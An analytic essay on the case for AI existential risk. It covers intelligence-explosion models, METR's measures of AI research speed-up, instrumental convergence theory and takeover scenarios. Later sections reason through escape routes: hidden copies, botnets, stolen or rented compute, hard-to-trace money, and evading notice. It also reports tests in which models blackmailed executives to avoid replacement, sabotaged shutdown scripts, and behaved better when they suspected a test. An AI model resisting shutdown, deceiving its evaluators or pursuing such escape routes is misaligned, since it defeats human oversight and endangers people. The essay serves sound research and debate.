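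He could support the first point with work by economists, who found that keeping Moore's law going takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This seems to count against an intelligence explosion, but the figure comes from a period when the researchers were people, whose numbers did not grow automatically as chips improved. AI could change that because, as Bostrom pointed out, copying an artificial mind costs almost nothing once there is hardware to run it.

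The speed of progress can be written as c × I^q × L, where L is the number of researchers and q is below 1 if ideas get harder to find. Chip density rose about three-million-fold in the 43 years to 2014. If 18 times as many researchers were just enough to keep the growth rate steady over that period, q is about 0.8. If L instead rises in proportion to I, as it might if machines did the research, the exponent increases by 1, giving p ≈ 1.8. The feedback can therefore be explosive even if ideas get much harder to find.

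In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson similarly replied that the returns to AI software research might be high enough for progress to accelerate even without new hardware.

The reply's weak point is its assumption that research effort rises with I. AI researchers also need computers for their experiments, and some experiments take months. If a tenth of the work cannot be sped up, the whole can never go more than ten times as fast, however clever the machines doing the rest are. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is therefore stronger than his point about ideas.

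A different problem with his examples of modest improvements is that the choice of scale produces some of the apparent slowdown. In chess, exponentially more computing power has brought a roughly steady rise in rating points. But the rating scale is logarithmic, and every 400 points of advantage multiply the expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

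Even if Thorstad is right, the first premise may still be true, because the machine reaches 128 after sixty years in the row for p = 0.5. Slow growth, like the gradual change that Hillis expected, is a better objection to the fourth premise than to the first.

### What the time horizon measures

For most of this debate, nobody had data on AI systems doing AI research or anything close to it. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, now publishes some. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which an AI system is expected to succeed half the time. Length here means the time a human expert would need, not how long the AI works. METR times skilled people on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and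 fits a curve to the results.

The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means a tenfold increase per year rather than a threefold one. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

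A value of p above 1 would produce a shrinking doubling time. The shrinking seems to be recent, since METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity in a finite time and is the kind of curve the equation gives when p exceeds 1. But AI companies have also been spending more on computers and staff and finding better training methods. These changes raise c, and a rising c can shorten the doubling time without any feedback. The time horizon is also an imperfect measure of I, because a machine that could finish tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely intelligent.

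METR also acknowledges that, in its January 2026 set, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. It acknowledges too that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear criteria for success, and that AI systems do worse on messier ones. In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this last problem is serious. He compared the charts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and found that AI could handle only much shorter tasks in the companies' actual work. OpenAI's internal task horizon at an 80 percent success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict if extrapolated. Naam's data are closer to the work that would have to speed up for an intelligence explosion, though a few months is a short period for judging a trend.

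Lewis (2026) raised a more basic difficulty in *General capability*. Measuring how fast AI is improving requires a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature, and he argued that no such scale exists for AI capability. If a machine's ability is scored as 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years, its growth is exponential, but taking the logarithm to base 2 of the same scores gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is linear growth. A value of p therefore means little until somebody has specified what I measures. The argument about takeover requires a measure of planning, invention and persuasion, and a test made up mostly of programming tasks gives only weak evidence of those abilities.

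### The speed of research inside the companies

METR came closer to measuring the feedback itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR access to internal data and staff for eleven weeks. The blogger thezvi quotes the main estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, or standard tests, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

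METR was confident that the company had not achieved this by scaling up its training compute any faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed around 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty. People still directed the work, mostly using the models as assistants. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster, as one would also expect from Thorstad's bottlenecks.

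This is the best public evidence that the feedback exists, but it does not determine p. Suppose Anthropic's index measures the logarithm of ability and AI caused the whole acceleration. Then p would be about 1.3 if the growth rate doubled while ability rose tenfold, and about 1.1 if ability rose a thousandfold. The table shows how different those futures can be from one with p = 2. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

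Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

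A month earlier, however, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One of its models, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the laboratory attributed this to more computing power and investment, which belong to c.

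A steady index is compatible with a p above 1, since the feedback may have been too small to notice or may have only offset the growing difficulty of the research. It also shows that a company can hand most of its programming to AI without a visible acceleration, so the amount of code that AI writes is a poor guide to p. The News International reported that in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have had newer models in mind, but an executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend. The two companies' indexes also differ too much for their results to be compared directly.

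### The dates then and now

The early writers' dates have held up better than many forecasts about AI. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, a period that has not yet ended. Bostrom thought in 2000 that human-level machines might well arrive within fifty years. In 1998 he had made a case for superintelligence by about 2033, but he explained in a 2008 postscript that he had meant only to present the case for that date, and that he gave it a probability of less than 50 percent.

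Recent forecasts have changed a great deal. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. By January 2026 Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than that, and the group had moved its date for superintelligence to 2034, as HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported. The forecasts had moved earlier again by November 2026, when everyone who wrote the group's latest update expected an AI able to take over AI research to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI matching the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would exist before 2028.

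The biggest single reason for that update was METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the forecast and the assessment should not count as separate evidence. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, had previously put his median date for the AI researcher at about 2030. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the group had moved in the right direction but too far, and put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He also pointed out that small changes in an accelerating trend greatly change the date.

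These forecasts concern AI that matches the top experts, a lower threshold than Bostrom's, which requires a superintelligence to vastly outperform them. Going from the first threshold to the second could take weeks or decades, depending on p.

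## Why such a machine might seek resources and resist interference

A superintelligence threatens people only if its goals conflict with theirs, however soon it arrives. The argument's second premise is that they would conflict. The early writers supported this premise with short examples in which people give a machine a harmless task and it destroys them while carrying it out.

### The calculator, the paperclips and the Riemann hypothesis

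In Bostrom's 2002 example, a person asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing that person in the process. In 2003 he imagined a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

Yudkowsky had discussed the calculator story in 2001 under the name "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", after an unsolved conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The idea was older. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with a version in which the machine uses up the planet.

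These machines carry out their tasks very well, but their goals are mistaken. Someone who wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wants it for other reasons, such as understanding prime numbers or winning a prize, and those reasons limit what the person will do to get it. For the person, the proof is an instrumental goal, or a "subgoal" in the language of the time. If programmers make the proof a machine's final goal, they give the machine the task without the reasons for it. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody wants the solution badly enough to kill six billion people, but a machine that values only the solution has no such limit. Similarly, a company wants paperclips in order to sell them and stops making them when the warehouse is full.

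Yudkowsky called it "sheer gibbering stupidity" to make solving the Riemann hypothesis an AI's only final goal, but he thought people were drawn to smaller versions of the same mistake. Those who worried about controlling AI often proposed making one of their own subgoals a fixed rule for the machine, because they saw any dependence on context as a loophole.

He also described a second way the same disaster could happen: the machine has good final goals but does not think far enough ahead to see what its plan would do to people. This did not worry him much. He thought a simple check on how many grams of matter an action affects would show when the machine needed to think harder, and that a machine clever enough to rebuild the solar system would be clever enough to notice that doing so harms people. If such mistakes were a serious problem, he expected to see many harmless ones in the laboratory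 first.

### Why the machine would keep its goal

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a machine judges each of its options, including changing its own goal, by the goal it has at the time. He was answering the common objection that a superintelligence would see that making paperclips is silly and find something better to do. Suppose the paperclip maker expects to produce a trillion paperclips if it stays as it is, and none if it turns itself into a stamp collector. It will compare the two futures only by the number of paperclips, because it does not yet value stamps.

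Bostrom originally used this argument to reassure readers that a machine that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly, just as a true friend would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. But the same reasoning applies to a machine with a bad goal, so a mistake made at the start could become permanent.

Bostrom stated that the argument applies only to a machine with an explicit structure of goals and one clearly identified top goal. He thought people might not have a top goal, and he recommended building machines that do. The AI systems of 2026 are large trained networks, and their developers never wrote such a goal into them. Bostrom's argument applies to these systems only to the extent that training has produced something that works like a stable final goal.

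Even a machine that meets the condition might sometimes change its goal. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they trust it enough to make a deal. It might also add a goal of retaliating against anyone who harms it, because a credible threat deters attack.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* goes further and rejects the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This may be right about whether the agent is irrational, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what a machine would do. A machine that chooses actions by their expected effect on its present goal decides whether to abandon that goal while it still has it.

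### Selfishness without a self

A machine could resist interference in this way without fearing death. Yudkowsky argued that human goals centre on the self because natural selection worked mainly on individuals. Since evolution added this focus, a machine built without it would have no self-interest to suppress. A young AI asked about its own welfare might answer, "The welfare of what?" It would value its own parts as Yudkowsky valued his computer, because they were useful and not for their own sake.

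A machine like this would protect itself only as a means to its goals. Yudkowsky wrote that it would be just as content if another system with the same goals arrived from the star Aldebaran and took over the work. He also warned against deliberately adding self-interest, because other instincts hold human selfishness in check, while a machine whose only goal was its own value would be selfish in the way a bacterium is.

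He was arguing against people who expected resentment or ambition to appear in computer code on their own. His argument was a good one for the hand-designed programs he had in mind, but it works less well for language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of human writing. These models can pick up human behavior by imitation, including behavior from stories about machines that rebel.

### From examples to a general claim

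Yudkowsky noticed in 2001 that some subgoals are "convergent", meaning that they serve many different final goals. His main example was becoming more effective. Another was turning all available matter, including human bodies, into computers. Even a tiny gain would justify this for a machine that placed no value on the way things already were. But a machine that could permanently complete its task might have no reason to keep existing afterwards.

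The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the idea widely known. Omohundro (2008) began with a chess-playing robot, arguing that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called such tendencies drives. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) compared the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

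His reasoning starts from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting energy and never ending up better off. A machine that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove such inconsistencies, and in the end it will behave as if it maximized a single measure of value, which economists call a utility function. It will then protect that function from change, and protect itself because it cannot pursue its goals once switched off. It will also gather space, time, energy and matter, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them.

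The first step is the weakest. Bostrom later observed that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets anyone who exploits them, and that removing the inconsistencies takes effort. But even with some inconsistent beliefs, the chess robot would be a problem if it could look far enough ahead to see that being switched off would stop it from playing future games.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom divided the general argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could therefore be superintelligent and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind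 that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Orthogonality is a claim about which goals are possible, and it does not make any particular goal likely. But Bostrom thought a machine that valued only the decimals of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that valued human welfare.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some goals would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed five such goals and gave exceptions to each.

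| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The system can go on working towards its final goal | A copy with the same goal can do the work |
| Keeping the final goal | Its future actions will serve the present goal | Changing the goal wins trust or saves storage |
| Becoming more intelligent | It makes better decisions | It can get reliable advice more cheaply |
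| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | Development costs too much or threatens its own stability |
| More resources | It can carry out larger projects | Rivals already hold them, or they cost too much to get |

Even a machine with a modest final goal could seek extra resources. Bostrom considered one that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specifications. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but a machine that maximizes its chance of success would continue as long as checking had no downside for it and no other action served its goal better. The argument depends heavily on there being no downside at all. A small penalty for using resources, or a rule that 99.9 percent certainty is enough, would end the checking, provided that the designers could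 make the machine follow it.

Supporters of the argument now rely less on badly worded orders. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that current training methods can produce many different final goals, which researchers find hard to predict or shape. It compares instrumental goals to refuelling, since drivers have many destinations but almost all of them have to stop for fuel. This version of the argument doesn't assume that anyone will ask for unlimited paperclips, but it does require evidence about the goals that training actually produces.

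### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Part of the convergence thesis can be explained by counting. Suppose a machine can either let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. If its goal is a random assignment of rewards to these four outcomes, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so continuing is best for three goals in four. If the running machine can choose among n outcomes, continuing is best for n/(n + 1) of goals, or 99 percent when n is 99.

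Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result of this kind. They worked with Markov decision processes, which model an environment as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

The proof depends on swapping rewards. For any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that only a running machine can reach produces a function that makes continuing better. Since different functions stay different after the swap, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour continuing as favour shutdown. If the running machine has more than one alternative, more arrangements favour continuing than shutdown.

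They defined power as the average value an agent could obtain from a state, taken over many possible goals. In the small case above, if the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the machine can expect 1/2 after shutdown, where it has no choice. It can expect 3/4 if it continues, which is the average of the highest of three such numbers. So the choice that most goals favour also gives more power. In a larger example, the video game Pac-Man, the best policy avoids being eaten by the ghosts for most ways of assigning rewards to the states of the game, even though most of these rewards have nothing to do with the real score.

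The shutdown result applies to agents that care about their average reward over the long run. An agent that cares only about its next step compares one next state with another, and when rewards are random, either is equally likely to be better. The theorem also assumes that the environment is finite and that the agent observes it completely and acts perfectly. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption of perfect action and showed that many imperfect decision-makers have the same tendency, as long as changing some setting can redirect them towards different outcomes.

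The bigger problem is that the word "most" counts every arrangement of rewards equally, although developers do not choose goals at random. If they succeed in making a machine value shutdown above everything else whenever people ask for it, it doesn't matter that most other goals would have led it to resist. Turner and colleagues accepted that designers try to specify good rewards, but thought it might be hard to find ones that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking. They also acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand when a power-seeking agent would take power away from others, so showing that a machine would avoid being switched off falls well short of showing that it would take over the world.

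### What random goals favour

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He found that it would tend to prefer options that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. He found no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that his results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

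A small calculation explains this surprising preference for certainty. Suppose one action leads to a single sure outcome, and each of two others leads to one of four outcomes with equal probability. The values of all nine outcomes are drawn at random from the same bell curve. A gamble's value is the average of four draws, so it usually lies near the middle, while the sure outcome's value is more often very high or very low. The sure action turns out best about 40 percent of the time and each gamble about 30 percent, which is a real but small bias, far short of the 99 percent above.

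Gallow also proved that, for any two particular actions, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. His critics answered that this is the wrong comparison. If 99 of a hundred possible plans begin with getting better technology, the best plan has a 99% chance of beginning that way, even if any two plans are equally likely to beat each other. Gallow replied that much depends on whether the agent picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it or decides afresh at each step, and that he was not at all confident what random desires would favour over a long series of decisions.

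I think the critics have the stronger argument in this exchange only where most plans start the same way.

 Whether they do is a fact about the environment, and mathematics about random desires cannot settle it.

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, took a position between the two. He found some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thought it might predict little, because often nobody can say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. Whether a laboratory is worth more than an army, for example, depends on whether the agent wants to cure a disease or conquer a country. The difficulty shrinks when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. If Tarsney is right, convergence predicts little about weak systems but much more about a machine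 that nobody can stop, so the second premise depends partly on the fourth.

### From useful power to ruthless pursuit

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would help with many goals but denies that this makes agents likely to pursue it at any cost. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for disaster requires machines that would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument that they would. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power may still give some weight to the welfare of foreigners, and so not destroy every competitor.

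Both comparisons rely on a human trait. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because some of his other goals concern other people. A machine with a hundred goals, none of which concerned people, would have no such reason to hold back. Having several goals therefore protects people only if at least one of those goals is to protect them and is given enough weight.

Thorstad thinks developers can probably achieve this. He accepts that machines will be misaligned to some degree, but a system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous. The known examples of badly learned goals mostly come from very simple systems. One program, rewarded when it could see few dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Language models are far better at interpreting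 what people mean. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine itself as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is a good reply to the early examples, in which the machine follows an order so literally that it causes a disaster. It is weaker evidence of how a model will act, because what a model says about an obviously monstrous plan may differ from what it does when an obstacle keeps it from finishing a job.

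### Two senses of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in the journal Ratio in 2021 that the case for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a summary by one of them, lists the premises they examined: superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. They thought the claim about control requires general, human-like intelligence, including the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the claim about goals, known as orthogonality, requires only skill at finding means to a given end. A machine might need general intelligence to escape human control, but it could then also ask whether a goal such as making paperclips is worth pursuing.

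Bostrom can answer by using the narrower sense of intelligence throughout. Planning, inventing weapons and persuading people all involve finding means to an end, and a machine that was superhuman at these would be dangerous whether or not it was wise. Such a machine could also reconsider its subgoals as often as it liked while keeping its final goal. Being able to ask whether a goal is worthwhile does not give a machine a motive to abandon it, just as many intelligent criminals can question their goals and still pursue them.

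The objection is still serious for anyone who believes that a mind able to understand moral truths must be motivated by them. Bostrom conceded that this might be true of a fully rational agent, but replied that a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever else full rationality requires.

### Tests of current models

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used simulated offices to test how 16 language models from several companies behave when an assigned goal conflicts with other people's interests. In one scenario, the model had a goal such as promoting American industry and could read and send company email. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1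 in 80 percent and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Some models noted in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o could not reveal whether a model would do something it recognized as unethical.

The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals, so these rates don't show how often models would do this in ordinary work. The models may also have recognized that the scenario was contrived. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 percent of cases where it wrote that it believed the situation was real, but in under 7 percent of cases where it wrote that it suspected a test. Most models still blackmailed when their planned replacement's goals did not conflict with their own. A machine of the kind Yudkowsky described would have had no reason to object to a successor with the same goal, so imitation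 of human behavior may explain some of the results.

A simpler experiment closely resembled Omohundro's chess robot example. In May 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7 of 100. The large drop suggests that o3 mostly put finishing the task first because nobody had told it otherwise, though this doesn't easily explain the 7 runs in which it disobeyed the instruction.

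Newer models seem to behave better, but the improvement is hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute replayed a July 2026 incident in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they more often wrote that they were being tested. A model that behaves well in response to signs of a test may behave differently elsewhere.

These results fit Yudkowsky's expectation that small failures would appear in the laboratory before large ones. They are evidence that trained systems can act to complete a task, or to keep running, against the interests of the people around them. None of these models tried to gather resources without limit. Their goals came from a short instruction or a habit acquired in training, and may be much less stable than the final goals in Bostrom's argument.

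### The Riemann hypothesis in 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge directed the search towards certain approaches, and Claude proposed and developed the arguments, doing more and more of the work towards the end.

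The problem evidently did not require a computer the size of the solar system. The proof shows that an AI system can work on an extremely hard problem for weeks, and outpace the mathematician directing it, without treating him as an obstacle or as raw material. That counts against any version of the argument in which great ability at a task is enough to make a machine ruthless about it.

Claude's case is weak evidence against the example as Yudkowsky and Bostrom described it. Their machine had the proof as its only final goal and the power to rebuild the solar system. Claude was helping a colleague with one task among many, on computers that other people controlled, and could not have carried out such a plan even if it had formed one.

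Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning about AI's abilities. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he called it the mathematical result people had named in advance as the canary for dangerously advanced AI. He compared it to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is below weapons grade. He expected the same methods to work for anything with a definite test of success, including building better AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. The disagreement is about the first premise. Testing the second directly would require a machine that could further its goal by taking what belongs to people and that had good reason to think nobody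 could stop it.

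## Gaining computing power, money and helpers through networks

The third premise is that a machine with a dangerous goal could use computer networks to get the means to pursue it. A program could look for at least four things online: computers to run on, money, people to help it, and access to systems that belong to others. Yudkowsky, in his remark about a newborn AI that takes over the global network in five minutes, treats the network as a single prize. But each of the four has its own obstacles, and a program might be good at getting one and bad at getting another.

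### Bostrom's superpowers and Ord's criminal underworld

Bostrom gave the fullest later account in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the book's sixth chapter for an online reading group, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover | Resource it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | None directly |
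| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Helps with all four |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support | Helpers |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | Computing power, money, access |
| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance, space transport | None directly |
| Economic productivity | Earning money | Money and what it buys |

Bostrom counted a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. A program that could break into computers as well as the best human expert would not qualify, because the world's many experts could work together against it. But he thought a program could use one strong skill to gain others. For example, a program that was brilliant at AI research but clumsy with people could give itself social skills.

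His scenario has four phases. In the first, researchers build a seed AI, which becomes more and more useful for improving itself. In the second, it takes over most of that work, sets off an intelligence explosion and may develop any superpowers it still lacks. In the third, it prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly while it makes a long-term plan and, if necessary, escapes from human control. Networks matter most in this phase, since the program can spread across the Internet to get more hardware and can earn or steal money to buy it. In the fourth, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the start so that they cannot interfere.

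In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, described how a program could take over without robots. Nautilus reprinted the passage in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). The program first gets onto the Internet and hides thousands of backup copies on badly protected computers around the world. It then hijacks millions of machines and links them into a botnet, a network that obeys one controller. It steals from the bank accounts it finds on them, and uses blackmail, propaganda or the stolen money to get people to work for it. By then, Ord wrote, it would be as powerful as "a well-resourced criminal underworld" and much harder to eliminate.

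Bostrom and Ord describe similar steps in a different order. Bostrom's program becomes superintelligent before it spreads through the network, while Ord's uses the network first and might then use stolen computers to improve its own intelligence, among other things. Ord's version can therefore begin with a less capable machine, so tests of present-day models are more relevant to it than to Bostrom's.

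Ord pointed out that human hackers and criminals have already done all of these things using only the Internet, which makes each step believable. But criminals have run botnets and stolen money for decades without coming close to controlling the world, so their record also suggests that the later steps are much harder than the early ones. A superintelligence might succeed where they failed, but their record is not evidence that it would.

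### Computing power

A modern AI model is far larger than the kind of worm that a five-minute takeover brings to mind. The Slammer worm spread about that fast, but it was only 404 bytes long. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that developers adjust during training. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would be about 2.5 billion times as large as Slammer. Sending one copy would take 13 minutes over a data-centre line of 10 gigabits per second, and more than four and a half days over a home line that uploads 20 megabits per second.

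Running the copy is harder than storing it. One working copy of the model in this example would need 63 home computers with 16 gigabytes of memory each. The calculation for each new word would have to pass through all 63 in turn. If each step took 30 milliseconds, the copy would produce about one word every two seconds. It would also stop whenever an owner switched off one of the computers, unless another held the same part of the model. A botnet of a million home computers could hold about 16,000 such copies.

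This weakens Ord's point about backups. People might never find every hidden copy on strangers' hard disks, but a copy can do nothing until it has enough hardware to run on. Smaller models need much less hardware, and some can run on one good home computer, but they are less capable.

Hardware also limits a version of the argument that relies on there being many AIs. Holden Karnofsky, an American grant-maker, argued on his blog Cold Takes that people should worry if a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet, comparable in size to the Earth's, tried to bring down civilization using only the Internet. He concluded that a large set of AIs without bodies should worry people too. None of these AIs would have to be superintelligent, but billions of them would need enough hardware to run on.

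The specialised chips that run large models quickly are scarce. Most are in data centres whose owners measure the electricity and bill customers for their use, so a large theft of computing time would be easy to notice. A program could instead rent computers like any other customer, but it would need money and have to pass identity checks. It could also stay where it is and secretly use its developer's machines. Those machines already hold its weights, so it would avoid both the long transfer and the search for hardware. The scarcity of chips therefore hinders escape more than misuse from inside.

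The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some of the necessary skills with RepliBench (2025), a set of 20 evaluations that cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computers, copying the model onto them and keeping it there. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives scores for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models had passed 60 percent by summer 2025. The leading models did best at simplified versions of obtaining computers and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto a new computer and keep their access to it. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted.

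Programs that score 60 percent on separate tasks can have very different chances of completing the whole job, because they have to complete the steps one after another. The table assumes ten equally hard steps and independent attempts.

| Success at each attempt | Whole job, one attempt per step | Whole job, up to three attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 52% |
| 80% | 11% | 92% |
| 95% | 60% | 99.9% |

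If each attempt at a step has a 60 percent chance of success, allowing three attempts per step raises the chance of completing the whole task from less than one in a hundred to about one in two. The real gain would be smaller, since a model that fails because it does not understand a step will probably fail again. Still, the result depends heavily on how many times a program can fail before somebody notices. Defenders may therefore be able to stop it by noticing failed attempts quickly, without having to make every step impossible.

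### Money

The early texts hardly discuss money. A later article in an American military journal, *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* (Eshelman and Derrick, 2015), describes a hypothetical machine that manipulates financial markets and spends the proceeds on satellite connections. Bostrom included earning money among the superpowers of a superintelligence, and in Ord's scenario the program steals it.

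Most money on a network is an entry in records that someone else controls. Banks check their customers' identities and can freeze an account when they suspect a crime. Theft is risky for a program because the victims complain, but a program that wrote software for clients under a false name might earn money for years before anyone had a reason to examine its account. Cryptocurrency can be harder to freeze, though a program may still have to pass an identity check to exchange it for ordinary money.

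Scale is a bigger difficulty. Suppose a thousand copies of a program each earned 100,000 dollars a year. Together they would earn 100 million dollars, enough to fund a great deal of crime, but the world economy produces more than 100 trillion dollars a year, at least a million times as much. Even if the program doubled its income every year, it would need about twenty years to match the world economy's current output.

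Trading might be a faster way to make money. In the discussion that follows *Superintelligence 8*, one participant feared a trading program that gathered trillions of dollars for its owners. Another replied that the world would permanently shut the stock markets before it let a single trader become so dominant. The reply is persuasive if everyone can see the fortune. A program could try to hide its wealth behind many companies, but each would need directors, accounts and tax returns, so more people might become suspicious.

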